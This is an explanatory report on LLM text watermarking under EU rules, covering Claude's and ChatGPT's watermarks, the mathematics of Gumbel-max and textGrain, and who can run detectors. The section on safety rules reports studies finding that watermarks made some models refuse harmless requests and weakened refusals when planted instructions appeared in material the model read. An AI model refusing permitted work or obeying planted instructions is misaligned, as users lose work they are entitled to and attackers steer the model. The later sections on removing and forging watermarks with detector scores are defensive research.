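Tracing a text to a customer would require longer passages, because checking more keys produces more chance matches. If a million customers each had their own key, and each key had a false positive rate of 1%, an unwatermarked essay would match about 10,000 keys. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the provider would need a false positive rate of one in 100 million for each key. In the simplified scheme, a typical watermarked passage meets that stricter rate after about 790 tokens, compared with about 135 for a single shared key at a 1% rate. An essay of 600 words would therefore be long enough to trace, but a two-paragraph message would be hard to trace.

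Two customers could work together to test whether their accounts share a watermark key by each asking Claude the same question thousands of times. A shared key should make both sets of answers favor the same words, while separate keys should make them favor different ones. But matching results would apply only to the accounts tested, and Anthropic could still use special keys for others.

The EU's AI Office could settle the matter by inspecting how Anthropic manages its keys, since it has the power to demand access to the system. Until somebody does, the assurance rests on trust. It is plausible, because separate keys would make detection harder and go against the European Commission's advice on personal data. A provider that wanted to trace its users could also more simply search any chats it had stored for the passage.

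### Effects on a model's safety rules

In September 2026, research suggested that watermarks might make a model less secure, a concern that had played little part in the August debate. Hale (2026) reported on the research, Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*. Lasso Security sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in such problems.

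Lasso applied SynthID-Text to six models, in the setting designed to preserve quality, and compared each model's behaviour with and without the watermark. It found that the watermark could change whether a model refused a harmful request. The watermark could also weaken refusals when someone had planted misleading instructions in the material the model was reading. For AI agents, it sometimes changed which software tool the model used and how.

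The size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the key. The overall refusal rate can hide the effect, because it stays the same if a watermarked model wrongly accepts ten requests that it used to refuse and refuses ten that it used to accept. Lasso Security therefore also counted how often the watermarked and unwatermarked versions disagreed on the same request. On some models, the watermark caused more of these disagreements than adjusting the temperature setting did. The results do not show how Claude behaves, because Anthropic's key and settings are secret.

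*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, an academic paper by Verma, Phan and Trivedi, supports the general finding. It reports tests of two kinds of watermark on several models. Some models became more helpful but less safe, while others became too cautious and refused harmless requests. A general loss of text quality did not explain these changes.

Verma and colleagues also found a fairly simple way to largely restore the model's original behaviour. The model writes two to four watermarked answers, and a second program picks the one that best meets standards of truthfulness, safety and helpfulness. The watermark remained as easy to detect as before, but the model has to write several answers for each one the user sees. Because the effect in Lasso's tests varied with the key, a provider might also be able to test several keys before release and keep one that changes the model's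 refusals very little.

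## OpenAI's textGrain watermark for ChatGPT in the EU

OpenAI developed its own watermark, textGrain, while Anthropic adopted Google's method. textGrain builds on a 2022 proposal that OpenAI worked on and then kept out of ChatGPT for almost four years.

### From a 2022 proposal to a legal duty

Scott Aaronson, then a visiting researcher at OpenAI, described the idea in November 2022. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes his description, in which the model would choose its next token with a "cryptographic pseudorandom function", a calculation whose results look random to anyone without the key. In December, Weights & Biases' *OpenAI To Watermark GPT Models, Mitigating Potential Misuse* reported that OpenAI was working on such a watermark because people might use its models to impersonate others and lie.

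OpenAI did not then add a watermark to ChatGPT's text. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news service, says that over the next few years there were repeated reports that OpenAI had a working system but was not releasing it. In 2024 OpenAI explained its caution. According to BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text*, the company feared that bad actors could get round a watermark and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. The second concern makes sense if many of these people use ChatGPT to translate or polish their own writing, since their honest work would then carry the watermark.

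Both problems remained in October 2026. OpenAI's tests show that fairly modest rewording defeats the watermark in a short text, and the company still describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". But the law had changed, and OpenAI had signed the Code.

### The plan of 5 October 2026

OpenAI said it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex for users in the EU, on all plans, "over the coming weeks". Elsewhere, including in the UK, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked. Rijo quotes the company saying that a regional start gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". OpenAI has not said whether textGrain will later become the default worldwide (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*).

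OpenAI did not explain what makes a text eligible for the watermark. This matters most for Codex, because much of its output is source code, which the European Commission's guidelines exempt. Codex's explanations and reports to the user seem the most likely to be watermarked, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Companies whose software uses OpenAI's models through its API can switch on the watermark for some models. This option became available worldwide on 5 October, and OpenAI is working with cloud companies to offer it through their services too. The watermark is off by default, so the Prague company with the homework helper would break the rule if it used an OpenAI model, forgot to switch the watermark on and had no other marking method. Anthropic's customers cannot make this mistake because Claude's watermark cannot be switched off.

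OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source. This would let other developers use the method with their own keys, and let researchers test it the way Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text.

ChatGPT's text had no watermark in August, so OpenAI needed the transition period for older systems, which ended on 2 December. It is unclear whether OpenAI finished the rollout in time. An explainer by the Japanese firm TIMEWELL (2026) still described the watermark's status on 6 November as "EU-first, rolling out". A search up to early December found no statement from OpenAI that the rollout was complete. Most outsiders cannot check by testing a new ChatGPT answer, because OpenAI restricts access to its detector.

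### The Gumbel-max method

Aaronson's proposal, the Gumbel-max method, uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every candidate token w a number r between 0 and 1. If the model gives w a probability p, the program calculates r^(1/p) and writes the token with the largest result. A low p makes the exponent large, which shrinks the result, so an unlikely token needs an r very close to 1 to be chosen.

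Here is one choice for "The weather today was cold and…", with the probabilities from the earlier example and invented values of r.

| Next token | Probability p | Number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40² = 0.160 |
| overcast | 25% | 0.70 | 0.70⁴ = 0.240 |
| windy | 12.5% | 0.80 | 0.80⁸ = 0.168 |
| damp | 12.5% | 0.30 | 0.30⁸ = 0.00007 |

The model writes "overcast". "Windy" has a higher r, but because it is less likely it would have needed an r above 0.84.

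Across all possible keys, each token is still chosen exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), compares the choice to a race in which each token runs a distance of −ln r at speed p, where ln is the natural logarithm. The token with the largest r^(1/p) finishes first.

A short calculation confirms that a token w with probability p wins with probability p. The chance that a token's r^(1/p) falls below some value x is x^p, so the probability density of w's result at x is p × x^(p−1). For w to win with that result, all the other tokens must stay below x. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the chance of this is x^(1−p). Multiplying the density by this chance gives p for every x, and integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives a total probability of p.

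To test a text, the detector recalculates r for each token and adds up the scores

−ln(1 − r).

A token with an r of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with an r of 0.99 scores 4.6. In text written without the key, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The score then exceeds a value s only if r is above 1 − e^(−s), which has a chance of e^(−s). The average score is the sum of these chances over all values of s:

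∫ e^(−s) ds from 0 to ∞ = 1.

An unwatermarked text should therefore have a total close to its number of scored tokens, as *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) also states.

When a model using the watermark has two equally likely words to choose from, both have the same exponent, so the word with the larger r wins. That word also has the larger score. The chance that both scores exceed s is e^(−s) × e^(−s) = e^(−2s), so the smaller score averages ½. The two scores sum to 2 on average, so the larger averages 1.5. Each such choice adds half a point more than the average of 1 expected without the watermark.

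Unlikely words give stronger evidence when they win. A winning word with a probability of 1/k scores 1 + ½ + … + 1/k on average, which is about 2.1 at a probability of 25% and 5.2 at 1%. The next table averages over all the words the model might write.

| Choice | Average score per token | Expected total for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text without the watermark | 1 | 200 |
| Two words, 99% and 1% | 1.05 | 210 |
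| Two words, 50% each | 1.5 | 300 |
| Four weather words | 1.95 | 390 |

With a threshold of about 234, the detector would wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked 200-token passages. Watermarked text would score well above the threshold if every word were chosen from equally likely options, but would usually fall below it if the model gave one word a 99% probability at every step.

### The same question, the same answer

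Once the provider has fixed the key, the Gumbel-max method always chooses the same next token after the same preceding tokens, because those tokens determine the numbers it uses to choose. If thirty students typed the same question into identical new chats, they would all receive the same essay, word for word.

机器之心 compares the method to a cook who chooses dishes by a secret code. Averaged over all possible codes, the cook serves each dish as often as intended, but while the code stays the same, a customer who repeats an order always gets the same dish. Such repetition is a problem for people who ask a chatbot for several versions of a paragraph and for software that generates many answers and keeps the best one.

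Sampling the next token without the key would restore the variety but remove the watermark. OpenAI wanted a setting between these extremes, with a clear measure of how much variety would be lost.

Nine people wrote its technical report, *textGrain: Entropy-Calibrated Watermarking for Language Model Text*. The first author is Xiang Li, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. The corresponding author, the statistician Weijie Su, joined OpenAI in May 2026 while on leave from the same university. Before that, Li and Su worked together for years on how best to detect watermarks, including Aaronson's.

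### An entropy budget

Li explained the idea with a simple example in an interview in China Science Daily, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). A model has a 50% chance of describing the weather as "warm" and a 50% chance of describing it as "cold". Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still comes up half the time. Any one key makes one of the words more likely, but the model can still produce the other the next time it answers.

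The drop in entropy measures how much the watermark restricts the model's choice of words. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit. If the key shifts the probabilities to 70% and 30%, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits, a 12% reduction. The table applies the same calculation to weaker and stronger watermarks.

| Chances of the two words with one key | Entropy left | Share of choice used by the key |
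|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% (no watermark) | 1 bit | 0% |
| 70% and 30% | 0.88 bits | 12% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.47 bits | 53% |
| 100% and 0% (Gumbel-max) | 0 bits | 100% |

textGrain limits this share to a maximum, β, which its designers call the entropy budget. At β = 0 there is no watermark. A higher β lets the key influence the words more, which strengthens the watermark and makes repeated answers more alike. The budget limits the average over all keys, so a particular key may use more or less than β at a particular word.

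Any watermark that keeps the model's probabilities on average must remove some entropy to be detectable. Sander and colleagues prove that such a watermark can't provide more evidence per token than the entropy it removes, though it can provide less.

### Blocks of words

textGrain sorts the tokens in the vocabulary into a small number of blocks and uses the key to influence only the choice of block. A program could in principle calculate the best use of the budget for every token, but a vocabulary may contain well over 100,000 tokens, and the program would have to repeat the calculation for each word it writes.

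机器之心 retells an example from the technical report, in which the text so far is "The morning was". The program goes through these steps:

1. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into random blocks. In the example, "warm" and "calm" form one block, "cold" and "sunny" another, and "mild" and "bright" a third. Their total probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%.
2. It draws up a table with a row for each block and several equally likely columns, and uses the key to put a random number in every cell.
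3. It shifts probability towards the cells with favourable numbers until it has used up the entropy budget. The rows must still add up to the original block probabilities, so the changes cancel out across the columns. Mathematicians call this kind of problem optimal transport, because it resembles planning deliveries from several warehouses to several shops at the lowest cost.
4. It uses the key to select one column. In the example, this changes the block probabilities to 4%, 69% and 27%.
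5. It picks a block at random with these new probabilities, then a word from that block according to the model's original preferences.

In the report's example, the model writes "cold". The block probabilities also allow a calculation of what the key did to each word.

| Next token | Block | Original probability | Probability with this key |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 1 | 30% | 3% |
| calm | 1 | 10% | 1% |
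| cold | 2 | 25% | 49% |
| sunny | 2 | 10% | 20% |
| mild | 3 | 15% | 16% |
| bright | 3 | 10% | 11% |

This key almost rules out "warm", originally the most likely word, and makes "cold" twice as likely. The model could still write "sunny" or "mild" if the user asked again. In this example, the key reduces the entropy by about a fifth, from 2.43 to 1.96 bits.

Using blocks can also weaken the watermark. "Cold" is still two and a half times as likely as "sunny", so the choice between them adds nothing to the watermark. If the two most likely words share a block, the key has little effect on which word is chosen.

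The detector does not need the model's probabilities. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026), it uses the key to rebuild the blocks, the table of numbers and the selected column. For each token in the text, it then looks up the number for the token's block, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and scores it with the same formula as Gumbel-max. Unwatermarked text again averages a score of 1 per token. If the same run of preceding tokens occurs more than once in a text, the detector scores only the first occurrence.

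### OpenAI's detection figures

OpenAI reports detection rates at a target false positive rate of 1%. The figures for psychology come from its test of different subjects and lengths, and the rest from a test of editing. The widely quoted figure of 17% applies to passages of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words.

| Text | Length | Words replaced by synonyms | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 200 tokens | None | About 80% |
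| Psychology | 400 tokens | None | About 95% |
| Editing test | 400 tokens | None | 92% |
| Editing test | 400 tokens | 10% | 66% |
| Editing test | 400 tokens | 25% | 17% |

OpenAI says detection rates are "substantially lower" for mathematics, because a derivation leaves little choice of words. It also warns that translation can make the detector miss a watermark, but neither Rijo nor 樊 gives a detection rate for translated text. Since a full translation replaces nearly every word, the rate is probably close to that for text with no watermark.

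Replacing a quarter of the words lowers detection so much because each replacement also disrupts the scores of the tokens that follow. Suppose that a score depends on a token and the three before it, and that a student replaces tokens at random. All four tokens are intact in 0.9⁴ = 66% of cases after 10% of tokens have been replaced, and in 0.75⁴ = 32% after 25%. At 25%, the watermark's signal therefore shrinks to about a third, while the random variation in the scores stays as large as before. Starting from a detection rate of 92%, this simple model predicts rates of 55% after 10% replacement and 13% after 25%, not far from the 66% and 17% that OpenAI measured.

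The same rate of editing would reduce detection less in a longer text. In a simple model where all tokens provide similar evidence, the signal relative to chance variation grows with the square root of the text's length. The watermark would then be detected in about 77% of 1,500-word essays with a quarter of their words replaced. OpenAI's figures for psychology improve more slowly with length than the model predicts, so a more cautious estimate is about half of them. Either way, the 17% figure does not show that a student could safely disguise a long essay by changing every fourth word. But a paraphrasing tool can change far more than that in a few seconds.

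Li, who helped design the watermark, thinks it works mainly against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged, and has little effect against careful rewriting. Like Claude's watermark, it also can't distinguish an essay ChatGPT wrote from one it only polished.

It is also uncertain how well the watermark works across languages. The method can work in any language, but Li told 樊 that settings tuned on English text cannot simply carry over to Chinese, whose vocabulary and statistical patterns differ. Developers would have to readjust the entropy budget and other settings. The same may well be true, to a lesser degree, of Hungarian or Finnish, and OpenAI chose to start in a region where most people do not write in English. Detection rates for the EU's main languages would show whether teachers can expect the same results for Polish and Portuguese text as for English.

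OpenAI ran its Astra model on several standard benchmarks with and without textGrain and found no meaningful loss of performance. Benchmarks mostly check whether answers are correct, so the results suggest that textGrain does not meaningfully harm factual accuracy or reasoning, but they do not address complaints like Gruber's about style.

### A proof that textGrain is harder to detect

Later in October, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee of the University of Pennsylvania proved that textGrain is harder to detect after editing than the Gumbel-max method. They asked when even the best possible detector could still find the watermark in heavily edited text.

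The answer depends on two quantities, p and q. (This p is unrelated to the probability of a token.) In a text of n tokens, a share of about n^(−p) still carries the watermark, so a larger p means less of it has survived. At each step, the model's most likely token has a probability of about 1 − n^(−q), so a larger q means the model had less choice. In a text of 10,000 tokens, p = 0.25 means one token in ten still carries the watermark, and q = 0.25 means the most likely token at each step had a probability of about 90%.

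For textGrain, the boundary between what a detector can and can't find is

p + q = ½.

Below it, the best detector makes fewer and fewer errors as texts get longer. Above it, no detector does better than guessing in the long run. The boundary for Gumbel-max is

2p + q = 1,

which is the same as p + q/2 = ½. A shortage of choice therefore counts only half as much against Gumbel-max as it does against textGrain. The effect of editing is the same for both.

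The table gives the boundaries as shares for a text of 10,000 tokens. It leaves out constant factors, which the theory does not determine, so the comparison between the two methods matters more than the individual numbers.

| How sure the model is of its top word | Share of tokens that must keep the mark: textGrain | Share of tokens that must keep the mark: Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (q = 0) | 1% | 1% |
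| 90% (q = 0.25) | 10% | 3% |
| 99% (q = 0.5) | 100% | 10% |

TextGrain loses nothing by this measure when the model has plenty of choice, as in an open-ended essay. But when the model has almost no choice, as in a mathematical derivation, textGrain is at the limit even before anyone edits the text, while Gumbel-max could still survive heavy editing. The boundaries describe a trend as texts get longer and longer, so they do not predict the detection rate for a particular 400-token answer.

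Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that varied answers don't require this loss, by constructing a simple watermark that removes the same amount of entropy as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain does not. They trace the weakness to the small, fixed number of columns in textGrain's table. With Gumbel-max, a word with a 1% probability is chosen only if its number is extremely high, so it scores 5.2 on average and stands out even if few such words survive. With textGrain, a rare word's number can be no higher than the highest among a few columns, so with four columns the average score would be at most about 2.1.

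OpenAI could therefore strengthen the watermark by using more columns, though each would add to the computation needed to generate a token. It could also improve the detector without changing the watermark. Adding up the scores, as OpenAI proposes in its report, reaches the boundary when the number of columns is fixed, but it needs more text than necessary to make missed watermarks rare. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a detector that uses the same scores but counts how many are unusually high at several different thresholds. They prove that its rate of missed watermarks falls as fast as possible as the text gets longer.

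### Tests by Meta and a rival from Mistral

OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other watermarks it tested, including SynthID-Text, but its documents give no figures for the comparison. A Meta paper by Sander and colleagues gives some figures, which broadly support OpenAI's statement. Meta has an interest in the result because it has its own watermark, TextSeal2.

Sander and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, answer a collection of requests for simple explanations. They adjusted each watermark so that repeated answers to the same request would be equally varied. They then measured how many 200-token answers each detector found at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's. They repeated the test with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one.

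| Watermark | Detection rate, ordinary generation | Detection rate, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

The differences in ordinary generation are within the margin of error. textGrain's 89% is also higher than the 80% OpenAI reported for psychology texts of the same length, despite the stricter threshold. The two tests used different models and texts, and possibly different budgets, so this does not mean OpenAI understated its results.

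Speculative decoding makes a larger difference. When the large model rejects a drafted token and replaces it, most methods give the replacement a weaker watermark or none. The textGrain report has its own procedure for these replacements, which raised the detection rate to 84% but reduced the number of tokens produced in each round by about 5%. TextSeal2 avoided this loss of speed.

textGrain also takes more computing time, because the program must solve the transport problem before it can choose a token. Sander and colleagues measured 1 to 3 milliseconds per token with their version and 0.2 to 0.4 with a stripped-down one. For comparison, Google's tournament added about 0.09 milliseconds on Gemma 7B, though on different equipment. Over a 400-token answer, even 3 milliseconds per token adds only 1.2 seconds, which one reader might hardly notice. For a company that serves millions of people,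 it could be a substantial cost.

TextSeal2 keeps answers varied more simply than textGrain does, by mixing fresh random noise into the numbers from the key before running the Gumbel-max race. More noise makes the answers more varied but weakens the signal, so the amount of noise serves the same purpose as OpenAI's entropy budget. The French company Mistral announced another variation on 2 December. Its watermark also uses Gumbel-max but varies the answers by drawing on several secret sets of keys, according to Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*. Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

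## Who can check a text for a watermark

A watermark is of little use to readers who cannot check for it. A search up to early December 2026, four months after the marking duty began, found no large AI company that offers a text detector to everyone.

### Access by company

Anthropic's detector for Claude's text was in "private preview" as of 3 December, according to the company's help article. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups can request access through a form. Anthropic also gives access to some businesses that have to check their own Claude output to comply with the Act. A university can apply, but the list does not mention individual teachers. According to Nemecek and colleagues, Anthropic said in August that a public interface for checking text would follow. It still plans to widen access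 but gives no date.

Anyone can already use a free checker for files made with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, the checker runs in the user's browser and looks for a file's signed C2PA record, but does not check text. A teacher could use it on a picture that a student made with Claude, but not on an essay pasted into a submission form.

OpenAI similarly separates its public checker from its text detector. In August the public checker accepted images and audio, and OpenAI described support for text as a goal. By 21 November it also accepted PDFs, but OpenAI still listed only C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks as possible results, not textGrain. This could mislead a teacher, because if a student pastes a ChatGPT essay into a word processor and saves it as a PDF, the checker will probably find nothing even if the words carry a watermark. The text detector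 is open only to approved researchers and expert organisations, though OpenAI says access "starts with researchers", which suggests others may follow.

Google has published a detector for SynthID-Text, but developers can use it only to find watermarks made with their own keys. Testing Gemini's text requires Google's key, and in September Nemecek and colleagues knew of no public tool that could test Gemini or Claude directly. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, counts the company's TextSeal among the watermarks in real products. TextSeal's code is public, but checking Meta's own output also requires Meta's key.

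| Company | Signed the Code's section for providers? | Who can test its text, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Eligible organisations, on request |
| OpenAI | Yes | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Yes | No public tool found |
| Meta | Yes | No public tool found |
| Microsoft | Yes | No public tool found |
| Mistral | Yes | No public tool found |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | No | No public tool found |

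In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the software engineer Goedecke (2026) wrote in July that AI companies would eventually have to offer a free detection service to every EU citizen. Signatories to the Code promise roughly this for images, but they may limit plain-text detectors to verified experts. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations closely matches the expert users in the Code. The lack of any announced expert access at some other companies is harder to reconcile with the Code.

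On 2 December, the day the transition period ended, Byrne reported for the news site EUobserver that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, whose 2022 proposal led to textGrain, told EUobserver he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

A company with the watermark key can often recognise a long, unedited text from its own model, although the article's headline describes AI firms as struggling to recognise "their own creations". Without a watermark, this would be much harder. The company could run the text through each of its models and measure how closely the predicted words match the actual ones, but Goedecke explains that this would be very expensive and would wrongly flag people who write like the model. Essays that a chatbot wrote before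 its provider introduced the watermark will therefore remain hard to identify, however many people get access to a detector.

### A test of thirteen providers' tools

Detection tools for images and audio are more widely available, but they also have gaps. In August 2026, the news site Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS published what they called the first comprehensive census and evaluation of detectors from AI providers.

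The study covered 13 companies with at least a million monthly users, according to the web-traffic firms Semrush or Similarweb. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral, the maker of Grok, the AI-avatar companies HeyGen and Synthesia, the audio-generation companies ElevenLabs and Suno, and TikTok. The study excluded Anthropic because Claude does not generate photorealistic images or videos, so readers can learn little about text from the results.

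Seven of the 13 companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests, some of which checked whether the available detectors recognised images made with the same company's AI tool. Of the six companies with a detector, only one had a detector that recognised all of the company's own images.

The million-user threshold comes from the California AI Transparency Act, which began to apply on 2 August, the same day as the EU's marking duty. Indicator says the seven companies without a detector seemed to be breaking current law. The violation is clearer under California's law, which applied immediately, than under the EU's, which gave older systems until December. But California requires detectors only for images, video and audio, so it gives the companies no reason to open their text detectors.

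### A hundred hosts, a hundred keys

Even if every company made its text detector public, a teacher would still have to know which one to use. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because many companies can run the same model on their own servers and sell access to it. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all offer the same DeepSeek model and watermark its text, each with its own key. Anyone checking a passage would have to run it through a hundred detectors.

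The number is realistic. Hof could not find a reliable count of such hosts but thinks there are probably hundreds. Two well-known directories, from Artificial Analysis and OpenRouter, overlap by only about half, and both leave out smaller companies that Hof knows of.

Using all hundred detectors would also make false alarms much more common. On the same assumptions as the earlier example with ten detectors, the chance that at least one flags an unwatermarked essay rises from almost 10% to 63%. Stricter thresholds could bring this down to 1%, but a typical watermarked passage in the simplified scheme would then need about 345 tokens to be detected, compared with 135 for a single detector.

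The hosts could avoid this by sharing one key, but then a leak at any of them would damage the watermark for all. Someone with the key can work out the smallest set of changes that removes the watermark, or add the watermark to text that a person wrote. Hof points out that neither result means much after a leak, because an unmarked text may have had its watermark removed and a marked one may have been written by a person.

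A central detection service like the one Puccetti suggested would let each company keep its own key. Signatories of the Code have until February 2027 to connect their detectors, through such a service or in another way. Nemecek and colleagues say the companies need to agree only on how to submit a text and how to report the result, including a score and an error rate. The service would need the error rates to correct for the higher chance of a false positive when it checks a text with more detectors.

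The service would also need to know which companies to ask, and it might miss a small host that has not signed the Code. This limits what a teacher can learn from a negative result. Hof explains that identifying marked text is useful even if some companies do not take part, but the absence of a mark is informative only if nearly all AI text carries one.

Nemecek and colleagues consider it an open question how to check a text that has passed through several models. If ChatGPT writes an essay and Claude rewrites part of it, the detectors for both models might find a weak watermark, or only one might.

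### The companies' case for restricting access

OpenAI justifies its gradual approach partly by saying that views about the responsible use of text watermarks "are still developing". In 2024, it gave a more specific reason for not having released its earlier watermark. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI argued that even a low false positive rate produces many wrong accusations at a large enough scale. If schools checked ten million unwatermarked essays a year using a detector with a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag 100,000 of them.

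Limiting access to the detector reduces the number of checks and makes it more likely that whoever reads the result understands it, though it does not make the detector more accurate. This is a reasonable argument for limiting access while error rates for real student essays are unknown. However, a teacher who cannot use a watermark detector may turn to a style-based one instead. OpenAI withdrew its style-based detector in 2023 because of low accuracy, and similar commercial products are still on sale. If teachers relied on those products, keeping the watermark detector private could lead to more false accusations.

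Another reason for companies to keep their detectors private, which Friedl also raised, is that people could use a public detector to remove a watermark by trial and error. They could also adjust a human-written text until it appeared to come from Claude. Researchers had long assumed this danger existed, but Milis and colleagues say they are the first to measure how much a public detector would help.

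### How much a public detector helps an attacker

Milis and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, to generate watermarked answers to 1,000 questions. The answers averaged about 360 tokens. They tried to remove the watermark either by having a smaller model rephrase the whole answer or by replacing individual words. To test forgery, they tried to make the detector flag 1,000 human-written answers of about 220 tokens as watermarked. The detector's false positive rate was 0.1%.

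The attackers in the comparison had different amounts of information. One had no detector. Another could ask a detector whether a text had a watermark but got only a yes or no, so this attacker made increasingly strong changes until the answer was no. A third could see every token's score and so replace exactly the words that most affected the result. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against a two-key version of the Gumbel-max method, with both keys in the public detector.

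| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Detector with token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the watermark by rephrasing | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Remove it by replacing 10% of words | 6.7% | 8.4% | 97.8% |
| Forge it by rephrasing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Forge it by replacing 10% of words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48.3% |

Token scores make attacks much more effective. An attacker who has them can remove nearly every watermark and forge about half by changing one word in ten. Forging a green-list watermark by rephrasing succeeded up to 79% of the time. Milis and colleagues conclude that no company should publish a fully transparent detector. A detector that reports an exact probability for the whole text is almost as risky, because an attacker can change one word and see how much the probability moves.

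A yes-or-no detector helps attackers much less. Forgery succeeds at close to the rate expected by chance, because the answer doesn't show which words to change. Removal becomes somewhat easier, and the attacker can stop sooner, which leaves more of the text unchanged. But rephrasing already removed the watermark from four in five answers without any detector, and each attempt with one uses a query, which a company can limit. These results considerably weaken the argument that attackers make public yes-or-no checks too dangerous, but they do not address OpenAI's concern about false accusations.

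### Publishing half of a watermark

Users of a yes-or-no service still depend on the company that runs it. They have to send the company their texts, and other platforms cannot build the detector into their own software. Cryptographers have tried to design watermarks that anyone can verify with a public key but nobody can forge. According to Milis and colleagues, the existing designs either need an unbroken stretch of the text to survive editing or are impractical for predictable text.

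Milis and colleagues instead propose splitting the watermark between two keys. The program chooses each token using one of the keys, picked at random. The company publishes a detector with the first key and keeps the second key secret. Anyone can then check for the public half of the watermark, while the company can check for both halves.

The split makes the public detector weaker, because only half of the tokens carry the part of the signal it can read. By a simple calculation, it needs about twice as much text as the company's two-key detector to reach the same certainty. In the experiments, ordinary rephrasing without access to any detector hid 92% of the watermarked answers from the public detector and 82% from the company's.

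The second key lets the company detect tampering. In an untouched text, watermarked or not, the public and private scores should be about equal. An attacker who uses the public detector changes mainly the public score, which leaves a gap. To judge whether the gap is suspicious, the company takes the difference between the two scores at each token, randomly flips the signs of these differences many times, and counts how often the total gap is at least as large as the one observed.

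This protects the company against many forgeries, but not all. Attackers used the published token scores to replace up to 20% of the words in human-written answers, and nearly all of the results passed the public detector. The most successful attackers stopped replacing words partway to keep the gap small, and 45% of their forgeries passed both of the company's tests.

A rough calculation helps explain that figure. An unwatermarked text of 220 tokens should score about 220 with either key. The company flags a text as watermarked if the average of its two scores is above about 254, so an attacker who can change only the public score must raise it by almost 70 points. A gap of about that size between the two scores also triggers the tampering test. Whether a forgery passes both tests therefore depends largely on random variation in the private score, which the attacker cannot see.

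Milis and colleagues describe the added risk to the provider as "real but bounded". The risk to an accused student could be greater. Suppose a student rewrites a few sentences of a classmate's honest essay so that the public detector flags it. The teacher would see a watermark, and only the company could run the test that might expose the forgery. A company that publishes a detector would need to offer a quick way to request that test.

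The European Commission's ideal is a detector that anyone can run on their own device, but people can take such software apart and find the token scores, which make forgery possible. A service that only answers yes or no prevents most forgery, but users must send it their texts. For schools, the service seems the better choice, provided the company deletes the texts as the Code requires.

The experiments used fairly small open-weight models and the researchers' own versions of the watermarks. Milis and colleagues found that the split works with green lists and SynthID-Text as well as with Meta's method. They also tested attackers who had no detector but learned the watermark from a large collection of marked texts. These attackers could forge most texts when the key depended on the previous two tokens, but at most 3% when it depended on the previous three.

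### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Even with a public detector, people would still have to rely on the company's own account of how well the detector works. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this reliance is the central failure of the current system, more than any weakness in the watermarks. They sorted the main claims in the August dispute over Claude by what it would take to settle them.

Anyone can test some of Anthropic's claims about its watermark. The company says the watermark adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens. Users can check this by inspecting the text character by character and reading the token counts, and the results support both claims. Researchers would need Anthropic's help to find out whether the watermark makes Claude's writing worse, because they would have to compare answers from the same model with the watermark on and off. Checking the claim that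 Anthropic does not use separate keys to trace its customers would require an independent auditor.

Companies also keep their watermark settings secret. For example, a provider might switch off the watermark wherever the model has little choice of words. This could protect the quality of a factual summary but might leave it with no detectable mark. Nemecek and colleagues note that no company has disclosed whether it does this, at what threshold, or for how much of its output.

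Milis and colleagues think the lack of information encouraged people to assume the worst. One tool that promised to remove Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 stars, a form of bookmark, on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. They later found that the tool first tidies up unusual characters, which has no effect on a watermark in the choice of words, and then has a commercial language model rephrase the text, the same ordinary rephrasing they had already tested.

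Nemecek and colleagues set out five requirements.

1. **Matched outputs and scores.** Companies should release answers generated with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports its score as well as its verdict.
2. **Settings.** They should disclose how strong the watermark is and whether they switch it off for predictable text, including the threshold and the share of output affected.
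3. **Independent audits.** An accredited body should inspect how companies manage their keys. Companies should publish their detectors' error rates, and people should be able to dispute a result without relying on the company alone.
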